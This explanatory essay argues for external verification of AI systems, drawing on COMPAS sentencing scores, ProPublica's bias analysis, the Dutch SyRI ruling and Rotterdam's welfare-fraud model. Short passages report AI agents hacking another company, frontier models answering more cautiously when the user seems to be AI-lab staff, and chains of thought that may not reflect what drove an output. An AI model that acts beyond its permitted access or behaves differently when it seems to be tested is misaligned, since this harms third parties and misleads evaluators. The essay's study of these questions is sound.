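# The public-interest case for external verification of AI reasoning systems

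## What external verification means and why people ask for it

A large employer may use software to score job applications and interview only the applicants with the highest scores. Suppose an applicant with all the experience the advertisement asked for gets a low score and hears nothing more. The company that built the software could check whether the score was sound, if it chose to. The employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their later job performance, but it would have no such record for the people it rejected. The applicant can do almost nothing to check it, and may not know that software had a part in the decision.

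External verification means that people whom neither the developer nor the operator of an AI system controls check the system's behaviour or claims about it. The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the system. The operator is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer. Advocates hold that an AI system whose decisions affect society should be understandable, auditable and open to outside checks. They apply this both to narrow scoring tools and to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

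Their proposals vary a good deal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists audits of particular uses of AI, a single testing body for the industry, a government office that approves systems before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies. It also lists independent verification organisations, which in the main legislative version are private bodies that a state certifies to assess AI systems.

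### Models, weights and chains of thought

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the text of an application, into an output, such as a score or a written answer. What the function does depends on its weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs come closer to the ones the developer wants. A large language model, which produces text by predicting one fragment after another, has billions of weights. No engineer chose them by hand, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "mark down gaps in employment", so someone could have a copy of every weight in the hiring software and still not know why the applicant scored badly.

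Some other systems calculate scores with a short formula, and anyone with the formula and the data could recompute them on paper. When outsiders cannot check a system of that sort, the obstacle is usually secrecy, as with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used in sentencing. A court can order a company to hand over a formula, but ordering it to hand over a model's billions of weights would not make them readable.

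A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A reasoning model that screens job applications might write that the job requires five years of experience, that the applicant has three, and that the score should therefore be low. The chain of thought is output, as the score is, and nothing about how the model produces it guarantees that it reports what determined the score, even though it looks like the explanation that the weights fail to give. The applicant's postcode might have driven the score when the text mentioned only experience.

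### Publishing, explaining, evaluating and auditing

People use the word "transparency" for at least four activities, and each would give the rejected applicant something different.

An AI developer or operator can publish information such as a description of the training data, test results, or a policy on responsible use, but it chooses what to include. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) searched public sources on 1,002 mostly large US companies for nine kinds of disclosure about AI. Even with lenient scoring, it found none for 498 of them. Only 14% had a policy that mentioned human oversight of AI. Such a policy shows only that the company has written one, and an applicant scored by AI would learn little from it about whether any human looked at her score.

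An explanation covers a single decision. It might show an applicant which parts of her application lowered her score and what would have raised it, and she could use this to correct a mistake about her employment history. It would not reveal whether the software scores women below men with equal records, because that pattern shows only across many cases.

An evaluation is a test of what a system does or can do, whoever runs it. A tester could submit several thousand pairs of applications, identical except for the name at the top, and compare the scores. If the scores differ systematically, the tester has learned that the name affects them, without needing to know how the software works. Somebody still has to decide whether the measured gap, say two points in a hundred, is too large.

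An audit is external verification against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported finding. For example, an auditor might compare a measured difference between groups with a legal limit and report whether the system stays within it. The finding therefore depends heavily on who wrote the standard. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* contrasts checking whether an AI company kept its promises with an "independent crash test" of the product, in which government bodies and outside experts set the acceptable level of risk. Either could be an audit, but a company that promised little can easily pass an audit of its promises.

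### Who checks, and with what access

The developer is the best-informed checker of its own system. It has the weights and records, employs the people who built the system, and can test it before release, but it also decides when the testing is good enough. A customer, such as an employer that wants software to screen job applicants, can try the software on its own cases and refuse to buy it. But the contract may limit what the customer can examine, and an employer that finds its screening breaks discrimination law is itself liable. An outside assessor, the person or body that carries out external verification, starts with neither the developer's interest in releasing the system nor the customer's interest in avoiding liability. However, the assessor needs access, which requires either the consent of the developer or operator or a law that compels them to grant it.

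Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to run the paired applications. Any customer has this access in some form. It may not include the chain of thought, which a developer can withhold or replace with a summary. White-box access adds the model's weights and its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. An assessor can then look for signs that the model has inferred an applicant's sex from other details, and can change the internal numbers to see whether the score changes.

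Access to documents and staff yields evidence about the developer as well as the model. The documents include internal evaluations, incident reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. An assessor who has the model's weights but no records may find a fault and be unable to tell whether the developer knew of it before release. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Assessors who see less can draw only weaker conclusions, so one proposal grades frontier AI audits by assurance level.

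Closer access can also make an assessor less independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo objected that evaluators who have a desk and a badge and go to Friday staff drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither disputes that evaluators see less when they work from outside the company.

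### Five grounds for the demand

1. People must be able to contest decisions about them. The applicant cannot dispute a score she has never heard of, or correct data she cannot see. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a 2026 survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

2. Public power must answer for itself. When a court or a welfare office acts on a score, the state is using its authority over somebody and owes that person reasons it can defend in the open. Buying the software from a private company does not pass the duty on to the company.

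3. Developers know more about their systems than the public does, and they gain from favourable reports. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that AI companies now decide both what the public learns and what counts as passing. Both writers campaign for independent verification, but the conflict of interest they describe does not depend on anyone's bad faith.

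4. Harm can fall on people who never chose the system. A dissatisfied customer can leave, whereas a bystander has no contract to cancel. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a separate company, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) recounts.

5. Outsiders find errors that insiders miss. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. A developer whose testers identify themselves as staff could therefore get a slightly flattering picture of its own model.

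These reasons don't all require the same check. The applicant could use an explanation of her score to contest it, but that explanation wouldn't help a company attacked by someone else's agents. The company would benefit from having those agents evaluated before release. The argument from conflict of interest doesn't require a particular test, only that someone other than the developer run it or at least judge the result.

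### The case against

Some critics think it is misplaced to want to understand AI systems, because tested performance matters more. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows, because the drugs did well in trials. By the same reasoning, hiring software that picks good staff and treats groups alike is better than software that does both worse but can be explained. This seems right, and it is a reason not to insist on an explanation in every case. It is a much weaker argument against outside checking, since somebody still has to judge the trial. Freedman and Hadfield use the same comparison for the opposite purpose, noting that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their results suffice.

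Another worry is that disclosure endangers trade secrets and security. Anyone who copies a model's weights has most of the product, and a published account of a weakness can help an attacker. Amodei's proposal therefore lets Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right undermines verification from the start. Edwards told Krywko that she expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Letting assessors read confidential material under a duty of secrecy, without publishing it, removes part of the worry, but each additional person with access to the weights gives thieves another way to get them.

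Audits are also expensive and can give false reassurance. Chiodo holds that an audit team needs expertise to match the development team role for role, and a small developer would struggle to pay for that. False reassurance arises when an auditor examines one narrow question and the public takes "audited" to mean that the whole system was approved. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". If that happens, the applicant is worse off than before the audit, because the employer can respond to her complaint by pointing to a certificate.

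Finally, the methods are immature. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and Transluce's result is a problem for outside assessors as well as developers. The chain of thought in older models sometimes contained a remark identifying the user, but in newer models it does not, so a reader gets no warning that the behaviour may have shifted. Chiodo would sample the model when nothing suggests to it that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems, and admits of the wider difficulty: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." The immaturity of the methods is a much stronger objection to claims about frontier models in general than to the paired applications, where the test is simple and the question is narrow.

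### Whom the public wants to do the testing

*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Verasight asked to what extent respondents supported or opposed several AI regulations, including a requirement that AI companies have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Of those who answered, 53% strongly supported the requirement, 36% supported it and 11% opposed it.

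The question mentioned no drawbacks, and respondents liked the other safety rules on the list as much or nearly as much. Compulsory disclosure of safety tests had 89% support, and a federal power to block risky systems had 80%. So the figure may partly reflect a general liking for safety. However, mentioning a drawback seems to change support little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults in late September, after the Hugging Face incident. But its question was about independent standards, and a company could in principle test itself against those.

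When pollsters ask who should check AI systems, the answers depend on the choices they offer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. Many people evidently wanted more than one tester, since the figures add up to more than 100%. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked more broadly which three bodies people would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. Just Capital asked who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety but did not offer independent auditors as an answer. A federal agency similar to the Food and Drug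 Administration, which approves medicines, led with only 23%, an industry coalition had 18%, and 20% were not sure.

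## COMPAS, a secret risk score used in sentencing

COMPAS is software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A private company, Northpointe (now equivant), developed it in the 1990s and keeps the formula secret. Northpointe's user guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of items such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but leaves out the weights.

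### How the score reached the courtroom

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the scores draw on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. Separate models for violent and general reoffending each give a number from 1 to 10. The company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each number ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

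Prison and probation staff first used tools like COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment. Courts later adopted them for bail and sentencing, where a high score can help keep someone locked up. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man who objected to the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included a COMPAS assessment with high scores for all three risks it covered, along with a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited the scores. In ruling out probation, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual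 who is at high risk to the community". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued on appeal that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because its calculation was a trade secret. The court agreed that he had this right and that he could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers. But it reasoned that he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could have corrected any wrong answers. The court also noted that the judge had seen nothing Loomis had not, which is true but mostly means that neither of them knew the formula.

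Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought being male might count as a risk factor, while the state said the software only compared men with men and women with women. The justices did not find out which account was right, but ruled that using sex was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

All seven justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider a score as one factor among several, but must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, how severe the sentence is, or whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the company keeps the weights secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have found signs of racial disparity, and that nobody had yet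 validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

The warnings are honest, but they don't help a judge decide how far to discount a score of 8. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent.

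### ProPublica's check from outside

Two months before the ruling, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS that did not require the formula or the company's consent. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They found errors in just under 4% of a random sample of 400 cases.

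The reporters had less than black-box access, since they could not enter invented defendants and see how the score changed. But they knew what had happened to real defendants afterwards, which a tester with black-box access usually does not. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence within two years led to a jail booking, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and compared predictions with outcomes for the 7,214 people they could follow for two years.

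| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black people.

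Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups, as the bottom row of the table shows. If anything, a high score slightly understated the risk for black defendants. On this view, the scores were fair because they were equally predictive for both groups.

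### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, and that when groups reoffend at different rates a tool that passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's. The proof needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
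- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly rates *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. Among everyone it rates high risk, the ratio of wrong ratings to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the correct ratings by that ratio gives the number of people wrongly rated high risk. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

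FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 3,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In the first group, 1,500 people reoffend and the tool catches 1,050 of them. For 60% of its high ratings to be correct, it must give 1,750, so 700 of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend, or 47%, get a high rating. In the second group, 1,200 people reoffend and the tool catches 840. It gives 1,400 high ratings, so 560 of the 1,800 people who do not reoffend, or 31%, get one. Nobody has treated the groups differently, yet a person who does not reoffend is about 1.5 times as likely to get a high rating in the first group as in the second.

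With PPV fixed at 0.6, equalizing the two groups' false positive rates makes their false negative rates unequal. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 31% would raise its false negative rate from 30% to 53%, meaning the tool would miss more than half of that group's reoffenders. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, an engineer can choose which inequality to accept but cannot remove them all.

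This does not fully vindicate Northpointe. Unequal base rates made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable in Broward County, but not the one ProPublica found. If the tool had missed white reoffenders only as often as black ones, at the same PPV, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The base rates are also based on bookings, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and equal predictive value means that the scores predict arrests equally well for both groups.

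Which error matters more depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova points out that some tools are used to direct help to people at high risk, so a false positive may give someone support they did not need. In sentencing, a false positive may lead to a longer sentence. Here ProPublica's measure seems more relevant to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and Northpointe's to a judge who must act on the score without knowing the outcome.

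### Checking the checkers

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

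A more serious challenge concerned ProPublica's findings on race. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica had calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later conduct. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the same data. They found that the score seemed to vary with age along a curve, although the company had described a straight line. Once they subtracted that curve, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. They also showed that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

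Outsiders established beyond much doubt that COMPAS's errors fell unequally, but they could not establish why. Northpointe could have resolved much of that dispute by publishing the weights. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the debate should have started with transparency, which was a more important goal than fairness and an easy one to reach.

### Lay people and short rules

In 2018, Dressel and Farid ran an experiment that challenged the usual defence of risk scores, that they predict better than people do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes the experiment and repeats it. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. Participants judged whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.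 A simple model that Dressel and Farid built using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Repeating the experiment under the same conditions gave nearly the same result. But the original participants had learned after each answer whether they were right, which no judge does. Without that feedback, people did worse, and statistical models clearly outperformed them on other datasets. Lay people's accuracy in the original experiment is therefore weak evidence of how judges perform in court, though the result for the two-fact model is harder to dismiss.

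Justice Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model using sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Angelino, Rudin and colleagues then published a rule, short enough to memorise, that predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. A defendant could check the rule in a minute and immediately see what is objectionable about it, such as the fact that it counts being a young man against him.

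These comparisons are now dated. Most of them use one county's defendants from 2013 and 2014, the 2014 study is older still, and none measures what a newer tool can do. But the use of risk scores has continued. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, describes judges and parole boards as relying increasingly on them over the previous decade, with COMPAS among the more prominent. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* defends such scores, arguing that a valid assessment can correct the common mistake of believing that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, when most such people are not. That is a good reason to give judges statistics, but it doesn't justify hiding the calculation from them.

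### A right to explanation

Under the ruling, Loomis could check his answers but not what the software did with them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in his position are owed more. She starts from a general account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. A right is justified if it protects an important interest under threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable.

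She calls this interest informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. If a state punishes people under rules they could not have known, they had no chance to avoid the punishment, and we normally think this makes it illegitimate.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough, and that job applicants need to know the rule used to judge them and the reasons for thinking it appropriate. Her example is Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers repeatedly rejected after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and would not know what "red" measured or why it might be a bad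 reason to reject them.

To keep the burden low, she would require decision-makers to give only a general description of the rule, not a reconstruction of each decision. Experts, like caseworkers in a welfare office, would help people use it free of charge. When the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm, the right would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from working out how to comply. European data protection law arguably already contains such a right.

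In Loomis's case, the argument works better for challenging mistakes than for planning. He could not change his past arrests, even if he knew how much they counted, but he could have argued that the formula counted the same misconduct twice or was built for another purpose.

Two recent papers deny a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, hold that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to get, or a worse way of securing what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that where the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered along the way, making explanations verifiable by outsiders reduces accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right, though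 legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in particular settings. Sentencing is an obvious candidate because legality is at stake, so a defender of Loomis could accept most of their argument. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* defends explanation on different grounds, arguing that the public must be able to know how power over it works and to challenge that power, whether or not any particular defendant asks.

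### Is accuracy enough?

Much of the comparison between opaque software and drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows comes from the philosopher Alex John London. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argued that where medicine lacks a good causal theory, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients because some of their diseases will go undiagnosed.

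London's argument concerns a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but COMPAS does not seem to have involved one. If a three-line rule predicts about as well as COMPAS, a court loses almost no accuracy by using a rule it can read. The argument is stronger for systems that outperform any simpler alternative.

Accurate software does not guarantee good decisions, because a person usually decides how to act on its output. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. A judge given an impressive-looking score might also put in less effort. But Buijsman concedes that current explanations have mostly failed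 to improve how people use such systems. His evidence therefore supports testing the judge and the software together more than it supports demanding an explanation. It also leads him to prefer uses in which a person can explain the final decision without relying on the opaque system.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people who ask for interpretability really want to know that a decision is justified, to prevent discrimination, and to reconcile a machine's output with their own judgement. Krishnan thinks each of these can be achieved by other means. Discrimination, for example, shows up in the pattern of outcomes, which New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software examine. ProPublica's work supports this up to a point, since it found unequal errors without explaining any individual score. But the dispute over age and race shows a limit of this method, because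 someone who wants to correct a disparity usually has to know what causes it.

Zerilli and colleagues ask in a 2019 article whether critics hold machines to a double standard. Judges cannot inspect their own brains, and people often tidy up their reasons for a decision afterwards. If we accept such reasons from a judge, they argue, we should not demand an account of a program's inner workings.

Software should not be held to a higher standard than people merely because it is software, but holding both to the same standard does not help the case for COMPAS. Under Wisconsin law, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning has misused the court's discretion, and a higher court can overturn the sentence. A judge who refused to explain because the reasons were proprietary would not stay on the bench for long. Vredenburgh's right to explanation also avoids a double standard,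 since it applies to opaque human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms. A badly chosen weight in a risk score affects everyone the state scores, while one judge's odd view of young defendants affects only one courtroom.

### The trade secret, and a way to keep it

Northpointe kept the weights secret for commercial reasons, since a rival who had them could copy the product. The company told ProPublica the basics of the formula, such as that education and employment counted, but did not share the calculations.

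In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported how this secrecy had harmed a prisoner in New York. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. He went through his answers and found that one was wrong. Without the weights, he could not show how much the error mattered, and he could not get anyone to correct it. Being able to check his answers did not give him a real opportunity to dispute the score, as the court in *Loomis* had assumed it would for a defendant. Karlan and Kugelberg regard such cases as rare, but it is hard to know how rare when most people with a wrong answer cannot find out that it mattered.

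Courts can allow scrutiny of a trade secret without making it public, and they routinely do so by letting the other side's experts read it under an order not to disclose it. Wexler argues that these orders protect trade secrets well enough in criminal cases. Such an order would have let an expert recalculate Rodríguez's score with the correct answer. But getting one requires a lawyer, an expert and a judge willing to issue it, which few prisoners have.

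Kroll and colleagues proposed a more technical solution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which would let the state show that it followed a fixed procedure without revealing the procedure. Before scoring anyone, the agency would publish a cryptographic commitment to its formula. This is a string of characters that hides the formula but prevents the agency from substituting another one later without detection. With each score, the agency would issue a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that the committed formula, applied to this defendant's answers, yields this score, and would reveal nothing else. The defendant's lawyer could check the proof on an ordinary computer. If a dispute arose, a judge could order the agency to reveal the committed formula in private.

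The method would rule out some abuses, such as changing the formula for a particular defendant or altering a score by hand. It could also prove selected facts about the formula, for example that race is not an input. Kroll and colleagues add that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, because readers may not be able to tell from the code how a program will behave or whether it is the program the agency ran.

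But a proof that the agency followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Somebody still has to decide which facts are worth proving, and a formula that doesn't use race as an input can still produce the error rates that ProPublica found. Rodríguez would have received a valid proof even though one of the answers used to calculate his score was wrong.

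## SyRI, Dutch welfare fraud detection, and the European AI Act

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, and kept its risk score secret. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled on SyRI and reached the opposite result from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had also judged a secret risk score, COMPAS.

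### How SyRI flagged people

The law let SyRI draw on 17 categories of government records, including work, tax, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and whether a person had health insurance. In its 2020 judgment on SyRI (*ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*), The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. A separate agency combined their records and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the coded records through a risk model, a set of indicators chosen in advance. Each matching indicator added points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate,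 who decided which deserved an investigation. For those, the minister issued a risk report, which stayed in a register for up to two years.

The government had given parliament a few examples of indicators: a bank balance that grew very quickly within a year, a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time, and two benefit recipients who registered at different addresses but lived together. It never published the full list or the model. It announced each project in the official gazette, but it had no duty to tell residents that it was processing their data or that it had flagged them. Anyone could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but few people would think to.

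### Why the court rejected it

Several civil rights groups, including Privacy First and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief. The American Society of International Law reports that he warned in it of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

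The groups relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with private life only if a law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued about whether the state could justify it.

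That depended partly on how serious the interference was. The groups called SyRI a dragnet that used self-learning software. The state replied that it only compared existing records using "a simple decision tree", and did not predict who would commit an offence. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had shown them neither the model nor the indicators. They accepted ministers' assurances to parliament that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it. They also held that a risk report significantly affects a person even if no penalty follows, since several public bodies can use it and the police can ask for it.

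The state won on the purpose of the law. It cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the groups did not contest these figures. They argued that SyRI projects had produced nothing, but the judges answered that the state did not have to prove in advance that the tool worked.

The state lost because the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that its indicators had worked in practice. But neither the law nor the state's evidence let anyone see that validation, so the judges could not establish what steps the decision tree contained or how they had been developed. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. People whom SyRI had not flagged also could not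 find out whether the state had been right to process their data.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state admitted that it had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts. The judges did not think this was necessarily unlawful, but they were concerned that with so much data the model might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The state pointed out that analysts checked each hit for errors, but the judges considered this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret.

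Finally, no independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each participating body judged whether its own records were necessary, but none had to assess the effect of combining everyone's records. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The data protection authority exercised only general supervision after the fact. The state had carried out one privacy assessment for the whole law and none for individual projects, although it had run only five.

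The court therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court had found that no outsider could establish whether SyRI discriminated, but not that it did. The state bore the consequences of that uncertainty, whereas in *Loomis* the defendant had.

The ruling did not require the state to publish the model. The judges refused to order disclosure of the models from two earlier projects. They said the law fell short without insight into the model "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate". This suggests that a confidential review by independent experts before each project might have done much to save SyRI.

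### Inside Rotterdam's model

Because the state never disclosed SyRI's model, no outsider learned how well it worked. But the city of Rotterdam had its own welfare model. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests for such systems in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over a complete model.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some had to show bank statements, while others got home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model learned from past investigations that the city had labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but the "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes. It used 315 inputs, including age,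 gender, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each correcting errors left by the trees before it. An engineer could read any one tree but could hardly predict a score by reading all 500.

The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally included it, without names, in the code of a web page of charts that it sent to the reporters. The reporters used the data to run two kinds of test, counting the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city's own code did. In the simpler test, they compared the actual scores of different groups, such as parents and non-parents. In the other, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a parent in one and as a non-parent in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from parenthood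 itself.

Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. When the reporters changed only parenthood, that factor fell to 1.09 for parents with one child, so most of the disparity came from characteristics that often accompany having children. Language had a larger effect, with people 2.2 times as likely to reach the high-risk group in a copy of the data where everyone spoke poor Dutch as in one where everyone spoke it well. When the reporters changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man.

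The model also predicted badly. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". The training data may partly explain this. Age affected scores more than any other input, and young people scored highest, yet the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. The reporters could not have discovered this by watching whom the city investigated.

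However, they did not know which people in the data had actually broken the rules. They could show that the model gave young people higher scores, partly because of their age, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. ProPublica had the opposite problem with COMPAS, since it had the outcomes but not the software. An assessor needs both the model and the outcomes to determine whether errors affect some groups more than others, and why.

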